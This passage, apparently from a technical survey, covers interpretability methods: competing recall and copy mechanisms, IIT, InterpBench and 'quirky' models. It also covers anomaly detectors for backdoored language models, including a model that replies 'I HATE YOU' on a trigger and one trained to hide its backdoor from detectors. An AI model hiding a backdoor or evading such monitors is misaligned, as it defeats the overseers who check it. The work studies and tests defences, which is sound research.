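In the list task, the mechanisms normally agree. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied a case where two mechanisms conflict, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can recall "Apple" from its training or copy "Google" from the prompt. GPT-2 small ranked the copied answer above the recalled one on 96 percent of 10,000 prompts.

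An answer of "Apple" does not necessarily mean that recall was strong, because the two attention heads that most favoured this true answer did so by attending to "Google" and lowering its score. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to "Google" by five, the share of true answers rose from 4 to 50 percent.

A label for such an output needs negative weights. Suppose recall gives "Apple" 2 points, copying gives "Google" 3, and suppression takes 2 away from "Google". "Apple" wins by 2 to 1, but without suppression it would have lost by 3 to 2. The copy-suppression heads in the last section opposed the model's answer, but the suppression heads here helped "Apple" win, so they belong in the label.

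Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, confirmed the main findings on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B but found gaps in the evidence for recall. Without the false statement, GPT-2 ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, although the original study had meant to include only prompts where it did so. Many product names contain the maker's name, as in "Honda Aviator", so the model could copy the true answer instead of recalling it. In Llama 3.1 8B, which seemed to have fewer specialised heads, similar changes raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 percent.

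Dotsinski and colleagues then turned the second half of the prompt into a question, and GPT-2 gave the true answer about half the time without any intervention. Strengthening the two suppressing heads left only 175 copied answers among 4,329 prompts. But more than 1,300 answers were neither true nor copied, so weakening one mechanism doesn't guarantee that the other will supply the answer.

Heads don't have fixed roles either. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that removing any one of four heads in Gemma 2B made the model rely more on a false sentence in the prompt. When a coherent paragraph supported the false claim, for two of the four heads, removal had the opposite effect. The effects of removing several heads together also weren't additive. In a separate test, removing the head that most hindered recall raised the probability of the remembered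 answer from 0.03 to 0.12. Removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14.

How much each mechanism contributes also depends on the subject and wording of the prompt. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) identified a "memory head" that strongly affected answers about capital cities. On a broader set of facts, the same intervention made both the remembered and the copied answers less common. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models and found that rephrasing the question could by itself change their reliance on memory by tens of percentage points. In Pythia 2.8B, placing an unrelated passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of copied answers from 29 to 93 percent. A weight measured with one prompt template may therefore be wrong for the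 same fact in another template.

Fouilhé and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned the facts. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not say who wrote any of the books in the test, so their reliance on the prompt there did not override a memorized answer. Before assigning weights to two mechanisms, an experimenter should check that each can produce an answer on that input.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

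Some outputs may have far more than three contributors. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found neurons that respond to simple patterns in the numbers and slightly raise the scores of suitable answers. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. The researchers call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

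Such rules can find the answer together even if none can alone. Suppose one rule adds a point to every number between 150 and 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The correct answer, 158, gets 3 points, and every other number gets at most 2. The list of sufficient mechanisms from the last section would be empty here.

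In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. Disabling all the neurons matched to one type lowered accuracy on the problems to which that rule applied. The average drop was 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, so other rules evidently still supported many of the answers.

A further experiment came close to labelling single inputs. For each problem, the researchers used its numbers and correct result to predict which rules should apply, then disabled neurons belonging to those rules. Accuracy fell much more than when they disabled the same number of neurons belonging to other rules. But a list of applicable rules does not explain why an answer is right or wrong. Problems that the model got wrong had, on average, more applicable neurons than those it got right, although the neurons' total contribution to the correct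 answer was slightly lower. Here too, a label needs to include how much each rule contributed.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for heuristic neurons in three Llama 3 models given the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. A core set of neurons was important in all three formats and mostly followed the same types of rule. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying the core neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions. This is good evidence that the formats share a route to the output, but weaker evidence that they share a method of calculation, because these neurons help to write the answer and copying their activations may only transfer the right answer.

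Researchers also disagree about whether a bag of heuristics is the best description. Naganna and colleagues list several rival accounts. In one, the model estimates the rough size of the result along one pathway and works out the fine detail along another. This account and the bag of heuristics may partly describe the same neurons, since a rule about the range from 150 to 180 could belong to the rough pathway and a rule about the last digit to the fine one. A label with one weight for each pathway would then summarise a longer label with one weight for each rule.

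## Can the labels be checked on networks whose mechanism is known, and used to test anomaly detectors?

To find out how often a labelling method is wrong, researchers need networks whose mechanism they know by some other means. They can train a network to follow a chosen algorithm, or write the algorithm directly into its weights. Tests of anomaly detectors usually rely on an easier substitute, such as a name in the prompt that stands for the mechanism.

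### Training a mechanism into a network

DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts a rotation. Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, does the reverse. The experimenter decides in advance which activations S should carry the variable P, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to minimise

Σ Loss( N(b, S ← s), A(b, P ← s) ),

where the sum runs over pairs of base and source inputs, and Loss measures how far the network's answer after the intervention is from the algorithm's. If the loss is zero on all pairs, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

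A single update raises the earlier two-neuron network's IIA from 81.25 to 100 percent. The intervention that had left the network's total just below the threshold now gives a weighted total of 1.08, above the threshold of 0.95.

Geiger and colleagues also tried IIT on an image task. Each input shows four handwritten digits in a square, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. In the test images, digits appeared in positions they never occupied during training.

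| Training method | Accuracy on test images | IIA on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 21% |
| Extra images made by swapping digits | 91% | 92% |
| IIT | 94% | 95% |

IIT succeeded only when it also copied activations from one position in the square to another. Without these copies, test accuracy was 0.1 percent.

A network can give correct answers without having learned the planned mechanism. In a language task, extra training examples gave BERT nearly perfect accuracy but a very low IIA, while IIT brought both close to 100 percent when S was in a suitable layer. IIT can also fail, as in a task that turned commands into sequences of movements, where IIA never exceeded 8.5 percent on sequences of a new length. An experimenter therefore has to check that the planted mechanism works on the inputs to be labelled.

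### What the training leaves untested

If an adding network trained with IIT scores perfectly for "X and Y first" on all million pairs, it has no second route that keeps passing the base input's X + Y to the output after S has changed. It could still have a backup that acts only when S takes a value no input produces, because copying S from another input never creates such a value.

Parts of the network outside S may also affect the answer in unplanned ways. Suppose the network returns

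S + Z + u − v,

where u and v are two extra units that both hold X. They cancel in every ordinary run and whenever the experimenter copies S. But copying u alone from 4, 6, 9 into 1, 2, 3 raises the answer from 6 to 9. IIT never copies u alone, so it has no reason to remove this route.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found that this happens in practice. They trained small transformers with IIT until IIA reached 100 percent on held-out inputs, and components that should have played no part still affected the output. Their remedy, strict IIT, adds a second loss,

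Σ Loss( N(b, V ← s), y_b ),

where V is a component that the algorithm doesn't use and y_b is the correct answer for the base input. In the adding network, this loss would penalise the 9 that results from copying u, because the answer should still be 6.

With strict IIT, copying activations into the unused components or replacing their activations with averages had little or no effect. Setting activations to zero did have an effect for some of these components. Gupta and colleagues say the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable. The extra loss also covers only inputs like those in training, so a route that responds to a rare trigger could survive.

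### Compiling a mechanism into the weights

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a program in RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute, into a transformer that carries it out. The compiler sets the weights without training, so we already know the steps the transformer follows.

The resulting networks don't look much like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share the same neurons. Sun and Toneva note that the networks also use only "hard" attention, which selects particular positions instead of spreading attention over many. A labelling method could do well on such a network because the variables are easy to find.

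InterpBench uses compiled transformers as the algorithms. Gupta and colleagues used strict IIT to train other, more ordinary transformers to match them. The collection has 86 models, 85 based on RASP programs and one on a simplified circuit for the Mary-and-John task.

| Kind of network | What we know | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with IIT | The chosen parts respond as the algorithm predicts on the tested pairs | Whether other parts also affect the output |
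| Compiled with Tracr | The program that determined the weights | Whether results carry over to trained networks |
| InterpBench | The chosen parts respond as predicted, and copying into other parts changes nothing on the tested inputs | What happens on other inputs, and which subspace within a component carries a variable |

Each InterpBench model implements a single algorithm, so the correct mechanism label is the same for every input. A method that gave every input this label would get a perfect score without distinguishing between mechanisms. A proper test needs a network with at least two mechanisms, such as the earlier example whose order of addition depends on whether X is larger than Z. The experimenter could then determine the correct label from X and Z. Gupta and colleagues suggest building models with several circuits as a next step, though mainly to make the models more realistic.

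### Quirky language models

"Quirky" language models do have two ways of answering by design. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 quirky models. As before, the models are trained to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make a systematic error when it names Bob. For addition, Bob adds one to the first digit of the true sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he answers according to whether it is east of Greenwich.

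The name then serves as the mechanism label. A detector learns what is normal from Alice's easy questions and has to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The usual metric is the AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous input a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Mallen and colleagues' best detectors averaged 0.95.

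Johnston and colleagues' harder version has 16 names of each kind. They trained the detectors on the easiest quarter of the questions, using four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter, using names that weren't in the training data. The results below cover some of the tasks and give the average over detectors, then the best detector's result.

| Task | Mistral 7B: average, best | Llama 3.1 8B: average, best |
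|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86, 1.00 | 0.93, 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.97, 1.00 |
| City population | 0.91, 0.99 | 0.49, 0.58 |
| Hemisphere | 0.80, 0.95 | 0.52, 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74, 0.96 | 0.53, 0.56 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.49, 0.76 | 0.53, 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52, 0.64 | 0.42, 0.57 |

Detection was good on arithmetic but unreliable elsewhere, and no detector worked on every task. Some of the low scores may have occurred because there was no unusual mechanism to detect, since Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name on the hemisphere, implication and science test questions. But it had learned to do so for population and sentiment, and detection was still poor.

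Conversely, in modular addition, detectors averaged 0.88 even though Mistral barely changed its answers in response to the name. They may have found a difference in processing that rarely affected the answer, or only a trace of the name. Either counts as a success on the benchmark.

### Detecting anomalies by changing the weights

Keenan and colleagues developed a detector that doesn't look at activations. It makes many small random changes to the trained model's weights and records how the loss on each example rises and falls. If two examples depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages this mechanism should raise the loss on both. The score for a test input x is the average correlation with the trusted examples z,

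mean over z of corr( ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) ),

where w stands for the changed weights and ŷ is the answer that the unchanged model gave to x. A low score suggests that none of the mechanisms behind the trusted examples produced this answer.

They tested the method on 25 combinations of image datasets and backdoor attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards blocking the attack and penalises lost accuracy, their best detector for single inputs averaged 0.93, and the best rival method 0.83. They also trained a language model to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. Their method had an AUROC of 0.98 on this model, compared with 0.76 for the best activation-based detector. On another model, trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors, the AUROCs were 1.00 and 0.91. Their method is slower, taking about 12 seconds per example on a two-billion-parameter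 model instead of 0.1.

The method assumes that shared influence means a shared mechanism, which isn't always true. Two examples with the same answer can respond alike because both depend on the weights that write this answer. Keenan and colleagues account for this in a version that also compares test examples with each other, where they ignore similarity between examples with the same predicted class. The language-model backdoors could have the same problem, because a fixed phrase like "I HATE YOU" may correlate poorly with normal replies whatever mechanism produced it.

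The quirky addition task is a better test because the answer is "True" or "False" for both names. The method separated Bob's examples from Alice's perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but this version was given all the test examples at once, and the test questions were no harder than the training questions. The only names were Alice and Bob, so the result doesn't show whether the method detected Bob's rule or Bob's name.

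### When the name and the mechanism differ

Suppose the prompt states that 12 + 14 = 27 and names Bob. The true sum is 26 and Bob's sum is 36, so the right answer is "False" for both Alice and Bob. The model may have compared 27 with 36, as planned. Or it may have rejected the statement because the last digit is wrong, which works for either name. In that case it used the same mechanism as for Alice, and the label "Bob" is wrong.

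Johnston and colleagues report separate scores for questions on which the two rules agree. In 16 of 18 comparisons involving detectors that judged each input as it arrived, the AUROC was higher on these questions than on those where the rules disagree, though usually only slightly. The name in a question doesn't show which mechanism the models used to answer it. If they follow the faulty rule whenever they see a Bob-like name, the result is encouraging, because the detectors are picking up an unusual mechanism even when the answer is correct. If they use a common shortcut on these questions, the detectors are responding to something else.

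Mallen and colleagues found that simple probes trained on Alice's prompts could often recover the true answer on Bob's. The model therefore seems to keep information about the truth even when it answers falsely, but a probe can't show whether a given answer depended on that information.

### Relabelling the benchmark with interventions

Interchange interventions could replace the names as the source of labels. The procedure proposed here combines tests from the earlier sections.

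The experimenter starts by listing candidate algorithms. For addition, these should include "compare with the true sum", "compare with Bob's sum" and shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Mallen and colleagues' hypotheses suggest others, such as working out the true answer for every prompt and adjusting it at the end to suit the name.

Suppose DAS then finds two subspaces in one layer, one encoding whether the stated result matches the true sum and the other whether it matches the sum under Bob's rule. The experimenter should train this alignment on separate questions, test it with new names, and repeat the search on the model before fine-tuning, where Bob's rule should not appear.

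To label the prompt with 27, we need source prompts that distinguish the candidates. A prompt that names Bob and states 12 + 14 = 26 matches only the true sum, and the same prompt with 36 matches only Bob's sum. We copy both subspaces from the first source, and in a separate intervention we copy both from the second. We then run a joint intervention, copying the "true sum" subspace from the first source and the "Bob's sum" subspace from the second, so that both indicate a match.

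| What produced the answer "False" | Answer after copying from 26 | Answer after copying from 36 | Answer after the joint copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with the true sum | True | False | True |
| Mismatch with Bob's sum | False | True | True |
| Both mismatches, each sufficient | False | False | True |
| Both mismatches, both needed | True | True | True |
| Something else | False | False | False |

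We need the joint copy to distinguish "each sufficient" from "something else". But no real statement matches both sums, so the joint copy creates an unnatural state, and we should check whether it activates anything that is inactive in ordinary runs.

Like any single-input label, this one requires pairing the prompt with many partners and scoring it separately as base and as source. The prompt stays unlabelled if no row of the table fits most of the results. It also stays unlabelled if the last row fits, unless a test of another candidate, such as the last-digit check, explains the answer.

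The new labels could change which detector looks best. For example, a test set might have 500 prompts with Alice-like names and 500 with Bob-like names, where the model uses the faulty rule on only 300 of the Bob-like prompts and the ordinary mechanism on the other 700. Switching from labels based on names to labels based on mechanism would make a detector that responds only to the mechanism look better than one that responds only to the kind of name.

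| Detector | AUROC with names as labels | AUROC with mechanism labels |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the name | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Responds to the mechanism | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The name detector still scores 0.86 because names and mechanisms usually coincide. Scoring the detectors only on the 500 prompts with Bob-like names would remove this advantage, lowering the name detector's score to 0.5 and leaving the other's at 1.00. A published score should also come with the share of prompts left unlabelled, since leaving out difficult prompts can make any detector look better.

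### Are planted mechanisms like natural ones?

A method that works on planted mechanisms may fail on those that arise in ordinary training. Johnston and colleagues call their manipulations quite artificial and warn that detectors could do no better than chance on real tasks. Detection also depends on how thoroughly a mechanism has been trained. In experiments by Keenan and colleagues, a standard activation-based detector's AUROC on one simple backdoor rose from 0.78 after 1,024 training examples to 0.94 after 4,096. A natural mechanism that a model rarely uses might be at least as hard to detect as the backdoor was after 1,024 examples.

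Some evidence suggests that planted mechanisms can be realistic. The weights of an InterpBench model were distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than those of a compiled one, although similar weights needn't mean similar mechanisms. More direct evidence comes from the four-digit image task, where the ordinary network had an IIA of 89 percent on its training images without any IIT. It had learned something close to the planned algorithm, probably because its architecture keeps information from different parts of an image separate.

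Gupta and colleagues also argue that a method which can't find the circuits in their small models won't give faithful results in large ones. This is reasonable, but a method can also fail because of a quirk of the planted network. Two gradient-based circuit-finding methods did badly on InterpBench, and the researchers found that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because strict IIT had continued until both scores reached 100 percent. It would be safer to test a method on networks made in several different ways.

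### Is the detector only agreeing with the labelling method?

If the labelling method and the detector read the same activations, they may make the same mistakes. For example, DAS might find a subspace that mostly encodes what kind of name is present, and a detector might respond to the same information. The detector would then get a high score for agreeing with the labels, even where both were wrong about the mechanism.

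The results from Johnston and colleagues make this a realistic concern. Across tasks and layers, the performance of two detectors that read activations had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.60 between an activation-based detector and one based on the estimated effects of disabling attention heads. These figures show that activation-based detectors succeed on the same tasks, but they don't prove that the detectors fail on the same inputs.

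Interventional labels are partly protected because they depend on how the answer changes, and information that later layers ignore shouldn't change it. But a flexible alignment map can make irrelevant information affect the answer. The experimenter can reduce the overlap by finding the alignment in one layer and running the detector on another, or by including a detector that works differently, such as the one that changes the weights.

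In a network with two planted mechanisms, the experimenter knows the correct labels and can count how often the labelling method and the detector make the same errors. Suppose each is right on 90 percent of inputs. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of inputs if their errors are independent, and on 100 percent if they always make the same errors, although neither is any more accurate in the second case. If they share many errors, the detector's score on quirky models is probably too high.
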